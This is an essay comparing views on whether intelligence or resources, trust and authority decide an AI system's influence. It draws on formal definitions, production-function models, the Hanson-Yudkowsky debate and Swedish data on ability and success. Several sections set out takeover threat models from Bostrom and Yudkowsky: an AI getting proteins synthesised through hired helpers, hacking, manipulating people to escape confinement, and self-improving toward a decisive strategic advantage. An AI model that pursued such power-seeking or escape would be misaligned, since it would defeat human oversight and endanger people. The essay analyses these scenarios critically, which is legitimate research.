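# How intelligence and resources each shape an AI system's influence on the world

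## What intelligence, resources, context and influence mean

The influence of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the difference its actions make to the world. Influence depends partly on how well the system reasons and how much it already knows. It also depends on the system's resources, meaning what it can use, such as computing power, money, time, data, equipment and people's labour. And it depends on context, the situation the system acts in, including what its operators permit, who competes with it, what the law requires and who trusts it.

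Few researchers would deny that each of these inputs matters, but they disagree about how much, and so about what very capable AI would do to the world and how fast. Some think intelligence is decisive, because a sufficiently intelligent system will find or make whatever else it needs. Others think authority, trust and capital are decisive, and that intelligence is mostly hired by those who have them. A third view is that the inputs depend on each other, so the scarcest one limits the result however plentiful the rest become.

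A language model (a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to read and write) can be used in very different settings. In a chat window with no tools, it can only show text to one person, who may ignore it. It can also work as an agent, which means that surrounding software lets it take one action after another towards a goal. An agent with internet access, a budget of a few thousand dollars and a week could look things up, write a program, fix it when it fails, and pay a freelancer for the part it cannot do. If someone asks for a small online shop, the agent may be able to build it, while the model in the chat window can only give sensible advice.

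The model is the same in both settings, so the gap must come from the tools, the money and the time. But a much weaker model given the same budget and the same week would probably waste most of the money. Both observations are fair, and which one seems more important depends largely on what "intelligence" means.

### Two ways to define intelligence

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gathered some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and computer scientists, and boiled them down to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their longer paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), turns the sentence into a formula:

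Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent, a rule for picking the next action given everything that has happened. Each μ is an environment, which responds to actions with observations and rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, up to a maximum of 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that reproduces the environment, so an environment that takes one more bit to describe counts half as much. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low because it excels in one complicated environment and is useless in the rest. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions led to rewards scores higher.

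Nobody can use the formula as a test, because no procedure computes K in general. A deeper problem is that program length depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that this makes the measure "entirely subjective". Legg and Hutter had expected the choice of language to make little difference for highly intelligent machines, as long as the language was simple. Calling one system more intelligent than another assumes some weighting of tasks, so it is useful to ask which weighting is meant.

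Legg and Hutter deliberately left efficiency out of their definition of intelligence. Several definitions in their collection mention limited resources. They argue that this addition is superfluous if every real system has limits anyway, and wrong otherwise, because a machine that could solve everything on a very powerful new kind of computer would still be intelligent. They also point out that no one would call a rat with human-level abilities cleverer than a human just because its brain is smaller.

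This measure counts some resources as part of intelligence but not others. The chat window and the well-funded week are two environments, so the money and the internet access do not change the model's score. But if the model chooses better when it can compute for longer, then more computing power changes the rule π and raises the score.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, wanted the definition of intelligence to include the resources used. *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) begins by defining optimization power, which ignores those resources. Yudkowsky ranks the possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, then finds the share that are at least as good as the one the agent got. Optimization power is the base-2 logarithm of one over that share, measured in bits.

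If an agent gets the best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes, only 1/1,024 of the outcomes are that good. Its optimization power is 10 bits, since 2^10 = 1,024. An outcome in the best one in a million corresponds to about 20 bits. If one agent reaches a 10-bit outcome with $10 of computing time and another spends $1,000 to do equally well, their optimization power is the same. Yudkowsky proposed dividing optimization power by the resources used, which gives the first agent 1 bit per dollar and the second 0.01. On this view, intelligence is efficient optimization across many domains.

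The division is a crude measure of intelligence. An agent that picks outcomes blindly and keeps the best of 1,024 tries gets about 10 bits, and with 1,048,576 tries it gets about 20. Bits per try fall roughly five-hundredfold, although the method is no less intelligent. Yudkowsky soon conceded that the division was hand-waving and that one might have to settle for asking which of two systems does better with the same resources. That comparison is less informative but much less likely to mislead. Others have kept the ratio. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) defines one measure of expected performance over a chosen range of goals and environments, and another that adjusts performance for the computing effort each goal took. The AI researcher François Chollet treats intelligence as a conversion ratio from experience to skill.

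### When the definition settles the question in advance

Defining intelligence as the ability to get what one wants counts resources as intelligence. A dull heir to a billion dollars would count as more intelligent than a brilliant clerk with little money, and a general who won because he had ten times as many tanks would count as a genius. Anyone with power would also count as intelligent, so no event could contradict the claim that intelligence brings power, and the claim would predict nothing about AI.

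In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader asked what distinguishes intelligence from wealth and power, which also let people reach outcomes that would otherwise be unlikely. Another reader suggested that wealth is only outsourced intelligence, as when someone buys a phone that clever engineers designed. But the buyer needed money and no engineering skill, so the example instead shows that wealth can get someone a result without the intelligence that produced it. Yudkowsky replied that he never meant raw bits of optimization in a single domain to equal intelligence.

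Legg and Hutter's formula separates intelligence from resources because it evaluates every agent in the same full set of environments, including those where the agent starts with few resources. Their one-sentence version loses this separation when people apply it to a particular system with a particular amount of money.

Holding a system's means fixed separates its intelligence from its resources. Legg and Hutter's collection includes a definition by John McCarthy, who named the field of AI. He defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", which excludes hands, money and legal rights. Similarly, intelligence is best understood as how well a system uses the information and means it is given to achieve goals across many kinds of task. Two systems with the same documents, budget, tools and deadline can differ in intelligence, while giving one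 of them ten times the budget adds to its resources but not its intelligence.

"More intelligence brings more influence" is now an empirical claim, which may hold in some places but not others. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) treats the link among humans as a correlation, with intelligence currently going with more power or economic success and with fewer children, though either pattern could have turned out differently.

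For predicting what a system will do without knowing its goals, "power" should mean something like the breadth of outcomes the system could bring about. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that the word can also mean the ability to bring about what one desires, but that definition doesn't help when the system's goals are unknown. Under the broader definition, money, energy and computing power add to a system's power to the extent that they are useful whatever the goal, which the paper acknowledges is an idealization. Influence is what a system actually changes, and a system can have power of this kind without using it.

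### Affordances and the three kinds of capability

A system cannot affect the world without some means of acting, however intelligent it is. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of locked-in syndrome, in which a conscious person is almost wholly paralysed. Means of acting are usually called affordances. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2024) defines these as the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that a system's environment makes available. Examples include internet access, a robot arm and a million users.

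Sharkey and colleagues treat affordances as a separate item, which lets them split "what the system can do" into three. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do under some possible set of affordances. A chatbot stored on a disk that nobody has loaded still has the absolute capability to hold a conversation. Contextual capabilities are what a system could do right now, with the affordances it has. The stored chatbot has none, and a model that knows how to browse the web has no contextual capability to do so while it is offline. Reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever the system could do after gaining further affordances, starting from the ones it has. In the paper's example, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided, but if it can browse the web, it can find a calculator.

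The model in the chat window and the model with a budget have the same absolute capabilities, but only the model with a budget has the contextual capability to place an order or run code. The gap in their reachable capabilities is wider still, because the model with a budget can rent a server and use it to do things it could not do before. The model in the chat window can still have some influence, since, as Bengio and colleagues observe, even a system confined to an isolated computer can act through the people who operate it.

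A system's reachable capabilities also depend on its intelligence, because it has to notice a way to gain a capability before it can use it. Some people think intelligence determines influence, and others think capital and trust do. Much of their disagreement is about whether an intelligent system that starts with few resources can acquire the rest, or whether other people control access to them.

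Absolute capabilities and affordances can move independently. A model in training on a fixed body of text may gain a great deal of absolute capability, Sharkey and colleagues note, while the only thing it can do in its setting is predict the next piece of text. Extra affordances, for their part, guarantee rather little. Let Π₁ be the courses of action open to a system and Π₂ a larger set that contains all of Π₁. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the result:

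best expected value in Π₂ ≥ best expected value in Π₁

This holds if the old options keep their value, remain available and take no more resources to use. The two sides can be equal, in which case the new options were useless. The inequality concerns the best available course of action, which the system may fail to find. Intelligence affects how close the system comes to the best result its affordances allow.

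Having a channel is also different from having permission to use it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish affordances from permissions, the authorizations under which a system may use those affordances, and from the deployment context, meaning the intended use and surroundings. An agent might be connected to a company's bank account but authorized to spend no more than $100 without a signature. Firms, markets and the law form a wider context beyond the single deployment. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) warns against inferring productivity or welfare from capability, because a system can exceed people in selected domains without bringing a proportional economic or social benefit.

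Papers use "capability" in different ways. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) uses it for the actions an agent can carry out with the tools it has, which is close to Sharkey and colleagues' contextual capabilities. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", so a failed test may mean only that the system did not try. The cautious usage limits the word to what a system can be shown to do on a stated task under stated conditions.

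Some philosophers and AI researchers doubt that one can separate intelligence from context. In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) argue that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, much as a battery, a wire and a socket can light a bulb together but none can alone. On their view, an agent's performance will generally change if its context does, so intelligence is tied to particular tasks and there is no common scale for comparing the intelligence of different agents.

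It seems right that an agent does not have an ability apart from its context, but intelligence and context can still be compared. An engineer can swap batteries in the same circuit and see which gives the brighter light. The result holds for that circuit, and a claim about batteries in general would need tests in many circuits. The argument does rule out treating a single test score as a measure of a system's intelligence in every context.

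### Where knowledge fits

Legg and Hutter describe a game that separates knowledge from reasoning. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. After a few rounds, any sensible player says yes every time. Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. A dim player who has not spotted the pattern may say no at that point and live. Legg and Hutter hold that saying yes was still the intelligent choice, given what the player could know. The player needed a warning about the gun, because better reasoning about the notes would not have revealed it.

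Knowledge is what a system already knows about the world, a task or an opponent, as distinct from how well it reasons. Many definitions don't separate the two, and Bengio and colleagues count both as parts of intelligence, with reasoning as the process that combines pieces of knowledge into predictions and actions. It helps to separate them because one can change without the other. Sharkey and colleagues describe how a model that cannot carry out cyberattacks may become able to, without retraining, when its instructions include the documentation for attack software. A database that it can search has a similar effect. Some knowledge is therefore inside the model, and some is supplied from outside, like any other resource. Outside knowledge may be easy to get, like a public manual, or almost impossible to get, like a rival's plans or the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

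Training compute, the computing used to build a model, is also a resource at first, but once training ends, its results are part of the model's intelligence and knowledge. Inference compute, which the finished model uses when it works on a task, remains a resource that an operator can raise or cut from one task to the next. People often measure it in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. A comparison of two models that ignores how many tokens each one used does not hold resources fixed.

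### How the inputs combine

Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function. A common form takes two inputs, here intelligence I and resources R, and gives the output Y, meaning how much the system achieves:

Y = (a·I^ρ + (1−a)·R^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on intelligence. The number ρ (rho) determines how easily one input can replace the other, and economists usually express it as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−ρ). When the elasticity is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the scarce one limits output however plentiful the other is. When it is above 1, they are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other.

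If a = ½ and resources stay at R = 1, the effect of raising intelligence from 1 to 100 depends on the elasticity. At elasticity 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5), or about 1.98, and it stays below 2 however high intelligence goes. At elasticity 1, the formula reduces to √(I·R), which gives 10. At elasticity 2, ρ is ½ and output is (0.5·√100 + 0.5)², or 30.25.

| Intelligence (resources stay at 1) | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Output at elasticity 1 | Output at elasticity 2 |
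|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 31.6 | 266 |

The dispute about AI is largely about which column applies, and where. If resources also rise a hundredfold, output reaches 100 in every column, so the columns differ only because resources did not rise too.

The marginal return to intelligence is how much more a system achieves when intelligence rises a little and everything else stays fixed. At the starting point it is 0.5 in all three columns, and a 10 percent gain in intelligence raises output by 4.8 or 4.9 percent, depending on the column. By I = 100 the marginal return is about 0.0002 at elasticity 0.5, 0.05 at elasticity 1 and 0.275 at elasticity 2. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the effect of a very large improvement from small improvements at a balanced start, which partly explains why informed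 people can look at the same record and still disagree.

A low return to intelligence can also come from a low weight on it. With a = 0.1 and elasticity 1, a hundredfold rise in intelligence lifts output only to about 1.58. That is less than the 1.98 at elasticity 0.5, but output keeps rising without limit as intelligence grows. Someone who thinks trust and capital matter most may have a low weight in mind, while someone who thinks in terms of bottlenecks has a low elasticity in mind.

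The function is a way to state the disagreement and shouldn't be expected to yield measurements. There is no agreed scale for I. Bits of optimization power are logarithmic, so going from 10 bits to 20 means hitting a target about a thousand times smaller. That can be called a doubling or a thousandfold gain, and the choice changes the curve. R combines things as different as chips and a good reputation, and it may not stay at 1 if a capable system can earn more resources or persuade people to provide them. The elasticity surely varies from task to task. A system looking for a mathematical proof can substitute a good idea for a lot of computing, but a system developing a drug still has to wait while patients take it.

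## The case that intelligence decides

People who think intelligence decides how much influence an AI system has can accept that scarce resources limit it. But they expect a sufficiently intelligent system to acquire more resources, so their case depends on whether intelligence makes that possible.

Yudkowsky defended this view in 2008 in an online debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly. Yudkowsky explained his reasoning at greater length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the view its best-known statement in *Superintelligence* (2014). In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.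 According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book argues that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

The shared argument goes roughly like this:

1. Humans dominate other species because of how they think.
2. A more intelligent agent finds resources that others have overlooked, and better uses for the ones it has.
3. It can spend what it gains on more computing power or better software, which makes it more intelligent.
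4. If it is very strong in one skill, such as programming or persuasion, it can use that skill to get the ones it lacks.
5. A shortage of resources at the start is therefore temporary.

The argument also depends on the system seeking resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* partly supports this by finding that power is useful for most goals an agent might have. But it also proves that an agent's options often cannot be ranked by power unless one knows its goals. The ranking is most informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which are the ones Bostrom and Yudkowsky worry about.

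### Finding resources that others overlook

"A superintelligence's power resides in its brain, not its hands," writes Bostrom, who retells a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which an AI starts with only an internet connection and one helper. The AI works out how to design proteins that do particular jobs. It emails the matching DNA sequences to laboratories that make such molecules to order, then pays someone to mix the vials that arrive by courier, or tricks them into doing it. The proteins assemble into a crude molecular machine that accepts instructions, and the AI uses it to build better machines.

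The scenario depends on the world around the AI for laboratories, couriers and a huge stock of published science. Yudkowsky accepts that even a superintelligence might need a long time to build advanced tools if it landed in the thirteenth century knowing no physics or chemistry. So the claim is about a modern economy, where many useful things are for sale and the scarce input may be knowing how to combine them.

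Part of the scenario happened in 2020, when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. Yudkowsky had written that if pure thought could solve protein structure prediction, molecular nanotechnology was liable to follow very soon. No molecular factories have followed, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the later steps. This does not refute a claim about superintelligence, because AlphaFold is a specialized program that makes no plans.

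An AI could also take less exotic routes, such as earning money online, breaking into poorly defended computers or persuading people to work for it. Experiments in which AI agents run small businesses test the most ordinary of these, earning money.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In the third step, gains in thinking ability compound. The returns on cognitive reinvestment are the gains that come from using thinking ability to get faster computers, more computers or better software. Yudkowsky illustrates them with the multiplication factor k of a nuclear reactor, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to.

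Suppose an improvement of size 1 enables another of size k, which enables one of size k², and so on. If k is 0.5, the total never exceeds 2, but if k is 1.1, the fiftieth improvement alone adds more than 100.

The length of a round matters too. Yudkowsky points out that a 1.001-fold return in an hour is much better than a 100-fold return in a year if the agent can keep reinvesting, because the hourly gain compounds to more than 6,300-fold over the year. He therefore expects a self-improving AI to rewrite its code and rent existing computers rather than build a chip factory, which takes years.

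If k is below 1, self-improvement levels off. In one version of this view, work w improves the system by only log(w). With w = 1,000, the first improvement is 6.908. Adding that to the work raises the improvement to 6.915, and a further round changes it by less than 0.00001. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up growth across the whole economy, which is roughly the view Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson. If k is well above 1 and the rounds are short, a single project could get far ahead of everyone else.

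Bostrom models the same process with a rate of change. The speed at which a system's intelligence I improves is the skilled effort that goes into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improvement. If difficulty is a constant D and the AI supplies all the effort, so that effort equals I, then

dI/dt = I/D, which gives I = A·e^(t/D)

Here A is the starting level, and growth is exponential. Bostrom also considers a case in which people supply a constant effort c, and difficulty falls in proportion as intelligence rises:

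dI/dt = (c + I)·I

In Bostrom's model, if people alone would have doubled the system's ability every 18 months, the next doubling takes only 7.5 months once the AI contributes as much effort as they do. Ability grows more than a thousandfold in under 18 months. Most of this growth comes from the assumption that improvement keeps getting easier. Bostrom offers the model as an illustration and says nobody yet knows how the difficulty of improvement would change in the range that matters.

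Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step before it. He also argues that if each improvement to the brain had been much less useful than the last, brain evolution would have almost stopped, because mutations with small benefits rarely spread. A mutation that raises fitness by 3 percent has about a 6 percent chance of spreading through a population, while one that raises it by 0.03 percent has about a 0.06 percent chance.

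This is decent evidence against steeply diminishing returns, at least up to the human level. It doesn't show that k is above 1 for AI, because natural selection was improving brains from outside, and the record measures reproductive success, which may not track progress in designing software. Yudkowsky concedes that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over time, and that brain sizes are very weak evidence about the exact curve.

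### Cognitive superpowers

Bostrom lists six tasks that would matter to an agent seeking control of the world, and says that a system has a superpower if it sufficiently excels at one of them. He doubts that a single score could tell us how powerful an AI would be. Even if we knew that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, he argues, we would have no idea what it could do.

| Superpower | What it could bring |
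|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Higher intelligence, and other skills through it |
| Strategizing | Distant goals, even against intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Human helpers, release from confinement, influence over states |
| Hacking | Stolen money and computing power, control of infrastructure |
| Technology research | Weapons, surveillance, space colonization |
| Economic productivity | Money for hardware, services and influence |

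*Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes for an online reading group, explains that a skill counts only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. A program that outsells every human salesperson would still fall well short of that standard.

One superpower could lead to others. An AI that excels at AI research could give itself social skills. One that excels at strategy might arrange for human programmers to improve it, and a persuasive one could recruit people who have the money and equipment it lacks.

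It is less clear that a system could have one superpower and lack the rest. Bostrom imagines an AI that is brilliant at engineering, then notes that it might also need to interpret requests, foresee malfunctions and obtain materials. If technological skill depends on so many other abilities, an AI may need most of them before it has any superpower. The fourth step would then matter less, because the AI would have few skills left to acquire, but the starting point would be harder to reach.

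### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom calls a project's technological and other advantages decisive if they are large enough to allow complete world domination. Whether a project gains a decisive advantage depends on how far ahead it is and how quickly AI improves. In six Cold War technologies, the runner-up was between one month behind (putting a person in space) and sixty months behind (missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads). Such gaps would hardly matter if AI took decades to go from human level to superintelligence, but if it took days, the leader would reach superintelligence before any other project reached human level.

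Intermediate speeds can also produce a decisive lead. Suppose an AI takes nine months to go from human level to driving most of its own improvement, and three more to reach superintelligence. A rival on the same schedule but six months behind would still be three months from driving most of its own improvement when the leader reaches superintelligence.

Bostrom adds the qualification that an agent's power to shape the future depends on its abilities and resources, including its capital, and on how these compare with those of agents with conflicting goals. If it has no opponents, its starting abilities and resources hardly matter above a fairly low threshold. Bostrom thinks humanity today would already be above that threshold if we were united, patient and careful about threats to our survival. Such an agent could reach its goals without extra intelligence, though extra intelligence would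 get it there sooner.

When an AI system has opponents, its influence depends on its strength relative to theirs, and they may have more money, more computers and AI systems of their own. A rival can copy or steal the leader's ideas, and Bostrom expects governments to try to take over any project that seems close to success. So even on his account, intelligence is decisive only if the lead is large enough to outweigh what everyone else has.

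Hanson doubts that one project could get that far ahead. His example in the 2008 debate is the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team built tools to help them build better tools. In 1968 they demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood what computers could do long before most people, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. In his review of *Superintelligence*, Miles Brundage reports that Hanson makes the same point about AI, where innovation is also spread across many groups.

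Yudkowsky thought the difference was how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its ability to compete. Engelbart's team got better tools but kept the same brains. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would build on their earlier successes any better than human teams with tools. Engelbart is a good counterexample to the idea that foresight and a head start are enough, but weaker evidence about a system that, unlike his team, can improve its own reasoning.

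### Did intelligence make humans powerful?

Bostrom starts by observing that human brains have only slightly more faculties than those of other animals. These extra faculties let us pass on culture, so knowledge built up until we had spacecraft and hydrogen bombs. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and he expects our fate to depend on a superintelligence in the same way.

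But no individual human is very powerful. *Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody invented guns and metal cages by intellect alone. Many people developed them by trial and error, and language preserved what they learned. Perhaps a chimpanzee could have managed each separate step but had no way to pass it on. Humans would then owe their dominance to having crossed a threshold once, by acquiring language, and an AI that is merely more intelligent than us would not have a similar advantage.

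The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, objects on different grounds. He argues that brains grew far more before humans appeared than they did as humans evolved, but that the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. A supercomputer might therefore be to us what an elephant is to a mouse, with a much larger brain but not correspondingly more power.

Human history does not fully support either side. People used stone tools, clothing and fire to settle climates that chimpanzees never reached, so their abilities mattered long before writing or large states. But the enormous growth in human power over the last 20,000 years came mostly from accumulated knowledge and from more people dividing up the work, not from a comparable change in our brains. Intelligence looks necessary for all this, though it explains much less of the later growth.

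Yudkowsky agrees that the credit is hard to divide. He doubts that chimpanzees would ever learn linear algebra, even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain. He also makes the objection more precise. Suppose a civilization's success depends on how much thinking its members can pool. A hundred million people who pool 1 percent of their thinking are then equivalent to a million minds working together, while a thousand AIs that pool everything are equivalent to only a thousand. In that case, going from no pooling to a little could have mattered far more than any later improvement.

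He replies that AI systems start with much of what took humans generations to learn, and can share new knowledge much better than we do. Once an AI has mastered a skill, its operator can copy the AI, while each new human expert needs years of education. If better ways of passing on knowledge made humans powerful, still better ways could make AI powerful too.

However, copies need computers to run on. In Yudkowsky's example, the AIs overtake the people only when there are more than a million AIs, and the number of AIs depends on how much hardware their owner can afford. The reply to the cultural objection therefore relies partly on resources, which is a problem for the view that intelligence decides how much influence an AI has.

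Yudkowsky thinks human groups are weaker competitors than their size suggests. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played an online chess game against a team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that people combine their thinking badly, because the best players could not copy their skill into the others. He later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, and he acknowledges that this substantially weakens the evidence.

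Other groups, such as markets, do better. The 2025 book defines intelligence as predicting and steering, and Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* points out that markets do both. A market can use knowledge that no single trader has, but it depends on people owning things and trusting others to pay.

Another weakness of the comparison with other species is that an AI's inherited knowledge gives it no lead over people who have the same libraries. People can also use AI systems and learn from what they produce, while chimpanzees could not adopt human inventions. Yudkowsky points out that humans pulled away from chimpanzees because improvements in human genes never reached the chimpanzees, whereas poorer countries can catch up by importing what richer ones have learned. To get a lasting lead, an AI would have to make discoveries faster than others could copy them.

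Those who think intelligence decides how much influence an AI system has still need to show that this could hold when the system's rivals also have AI. People still can't copy a skill directly into someone else's head, so critics of this view have to explain why language would be the last threshold of its kind.

### What would count against this position

Defenders of the view that intelligence decides can always say that a system failed because it was not intelligent enough. Yudkowsky sees a similar danger in his own argument that a smarter agent may find options no human has imagined. He admits that the argument seems impossible to defeat, which would make it insensitive to reality, and he says the rest of his case is meant to stand without it.

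Yudkowsky also says he would conclude that an intelligence explosion was impossible if an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, running very fast and in many copies, worked on AI design but could not build anything better than itself.

Some evidence could come sooner. He expects a self-improving system either to stall without outside help or to take off quickly, with only a narrow range in between. Years of steady progress with AI doing much of the research would count against that view. So would a finding that each further gain takes many times more effort than the last. Studies of AI research on fixed hardware can help measure how much that effort grows.

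The claim that one skill leads to the others would look doubtful if AI systems became much better than people at programming but stayed mediocre at persuasion and long-term planning, despite serious attempts to use their programming skill to improve at both.

The claim about resources is easier to test. Researchers could give stronger and weaker systems the same small budget, tools and permissions, and let them reinvest what they earn. If intelligence decides how much they gain, the stronger systems should finish with more, and their lead should grow over time. If the lead stays small, or if the results depend mostly on which accounts and contracts the operators provide, intelligence is not the main constraint.

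A decisive strategic advantage would become less likely if rivals kept matching the leader's abilities as progress sped up. Counting the months between them isn't enough to tell whether rivals are keeping up, because in Bostrom's example a steady six-month lag becomes a decisive gap once improvement accelerates.

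## The case that authority, trust and capital decide

The opposing view starts from the fact that the most powerful people are rarely the best thinkers. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The person he was talking to asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concedes the objection, since his definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

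Defining intelligence more narrowly, for example as skill with abstract concepts, avoids this result, but then intelligence no longer looks like the main source of power. "The physicists are not running the world," Patel writes. He suspects that extreme power may correlate more closely with height than with this kind of intelligence.

Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, and that government gives its president a lot of authority. Patel thinks games like Go and Diplomacy are misleading examples because they reward little besides strategic reasoning. He accepts that an AI could have a politician's skills and drives. But developers currently make AI smarter by training it on valuable tasks such as coding, and he doubts that getting better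 at these brings much power.

Patel does think intelligence matters a great deal for groups. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to win through ordinary capitalist competition, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. Such a firm might charge less or deliver sooner, but it would still need customers, licences and a bank account.

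One reader objected that Amazon outcompetes other shops partly because, as an organization, it thinks hard about supply chains and land. That seems right, so outthinking and outcompeting are not really alternatives. The useful part of Patel's distinction is that a firm needs other people's consent to grow. Customers can leave, banks can refuse credit, and rivals and regulators can usually anticipate its growth.

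### Test scores, income and office

Patel gives no figures, but Tarmo Strenze's meta-analysis *Intelligence and Socioeconomic Success* (2007) pooled studies that tested people and recorded their careers later. Across 31 samples with more than 58,000 people, the correlation between test scores and income was about 0.2, so scores account for only about 4 percent of the variation in income. The correlation with years of education was much higher, at about 0.56.

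The link between intelligence and leadership is similarly modest. Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies (2004) combined 151 samples and estimated a correlation of 0.27 between the two, after statistical corrections. In a separate 2004 meta-analysis, Judge and Daniel Cable found a correlation of 0.24 between height and emerging as a leader. Patel's remark about height therefore has some support, although these studies mostly concern ordinary leaders rather than heads of state.

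Sweden has better data on top earners, because its army tested the cognitive ability of nearly all young men for decades. Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol (2023) matched the test scores of 59,000 men to their later wages. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at roughly one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

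*Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018), by Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer, used scores for more than a million Swedish men. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17 percent for cognitive ability, and in the top 5 percent on a measure that also included height and a psychologist's rating of traits such as persistence and social skill. But for every chief executive of a large company, there were more than a hundred managers who had a better combination of traits than the median chief executive and never ran a large company.

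Much the same is true of politicians. Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and colleagues studied all of Sweden's municipal politicians and national legislators in *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017). Members of parliament scored roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation above the population. Politicians also tended to outscore their siblings, so family background can't explain the whole gap.

So Swedes with money or office are clearly more intelligent than average, but few are exceptionally intelligent. This supports Patel's claim that the top of society does not select for the highest intelligence. The evidence applies less to dictators, or to countries where people gain office mainly by force or inheritance.

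For groups, Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a country's average IQ predicts its prosperity much better than a person's IQ predicts their income. The underlying data are disputed. The most widely used national averages, compiled by the psychologist Richard Lynn and colleagues, often rest on small or unrepresentative samples, and some are guesses based on neighbouring countries. Wealth also probably explains part of the correlation, since better schooling and health raise test scores. These figures therefore add little support to the claim that inventive societies become powerful, though the claim is plausible without them.

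### Why the human record may understate intelligence

One reader asked Patel whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. If power also depends on charisma, ambition, willingness to take risks and luck, the most powerful people will usually be strong in several of these without being the best at any. Intelligence could still be an important input to power.

Suppose intelligence has a correlation of 0.2 with success and both follow a bell curve. The most successful 0.1 percent of people would then average only 0.67 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, about the same as Sweden's members of parliament. Someone two standard deviations above the mean would be nearly four times as likely to be in that group as someone of average intelligence, but their chance would still be only 0.3 percent, so the example gives both sides some support.

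Keuschnigg and colleagues measured the average ability of people at each level of pay and found that the best-paid are no cleverer than the merely well-paid. Luck or connections could account for most of the largest salaries, which would produce this levelling off even if extra ability still helped the people who had it.

A second problem is that humans differ much less from each other than a future AI might differ from us. A correlation depends on how much the input varies. If intelligence varied ten times as much and each point of it had the same effect as before, the correlation of 0.2 would rise to about 0.9. The AI Futures Project, which published the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, makes a similar point about species in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It grants that nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but argues that Mozart was certainly smarter than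 a tree shrew, and that nobody could predict much about Mozart or the shrew without knowing this.

This reply shows that intelligence could be decisive for AI despite weak correlations among humans, but not that it is. The calculation assumes that each further step in intelligence has as much effect as the last, and no human data can test this far outside the human range.

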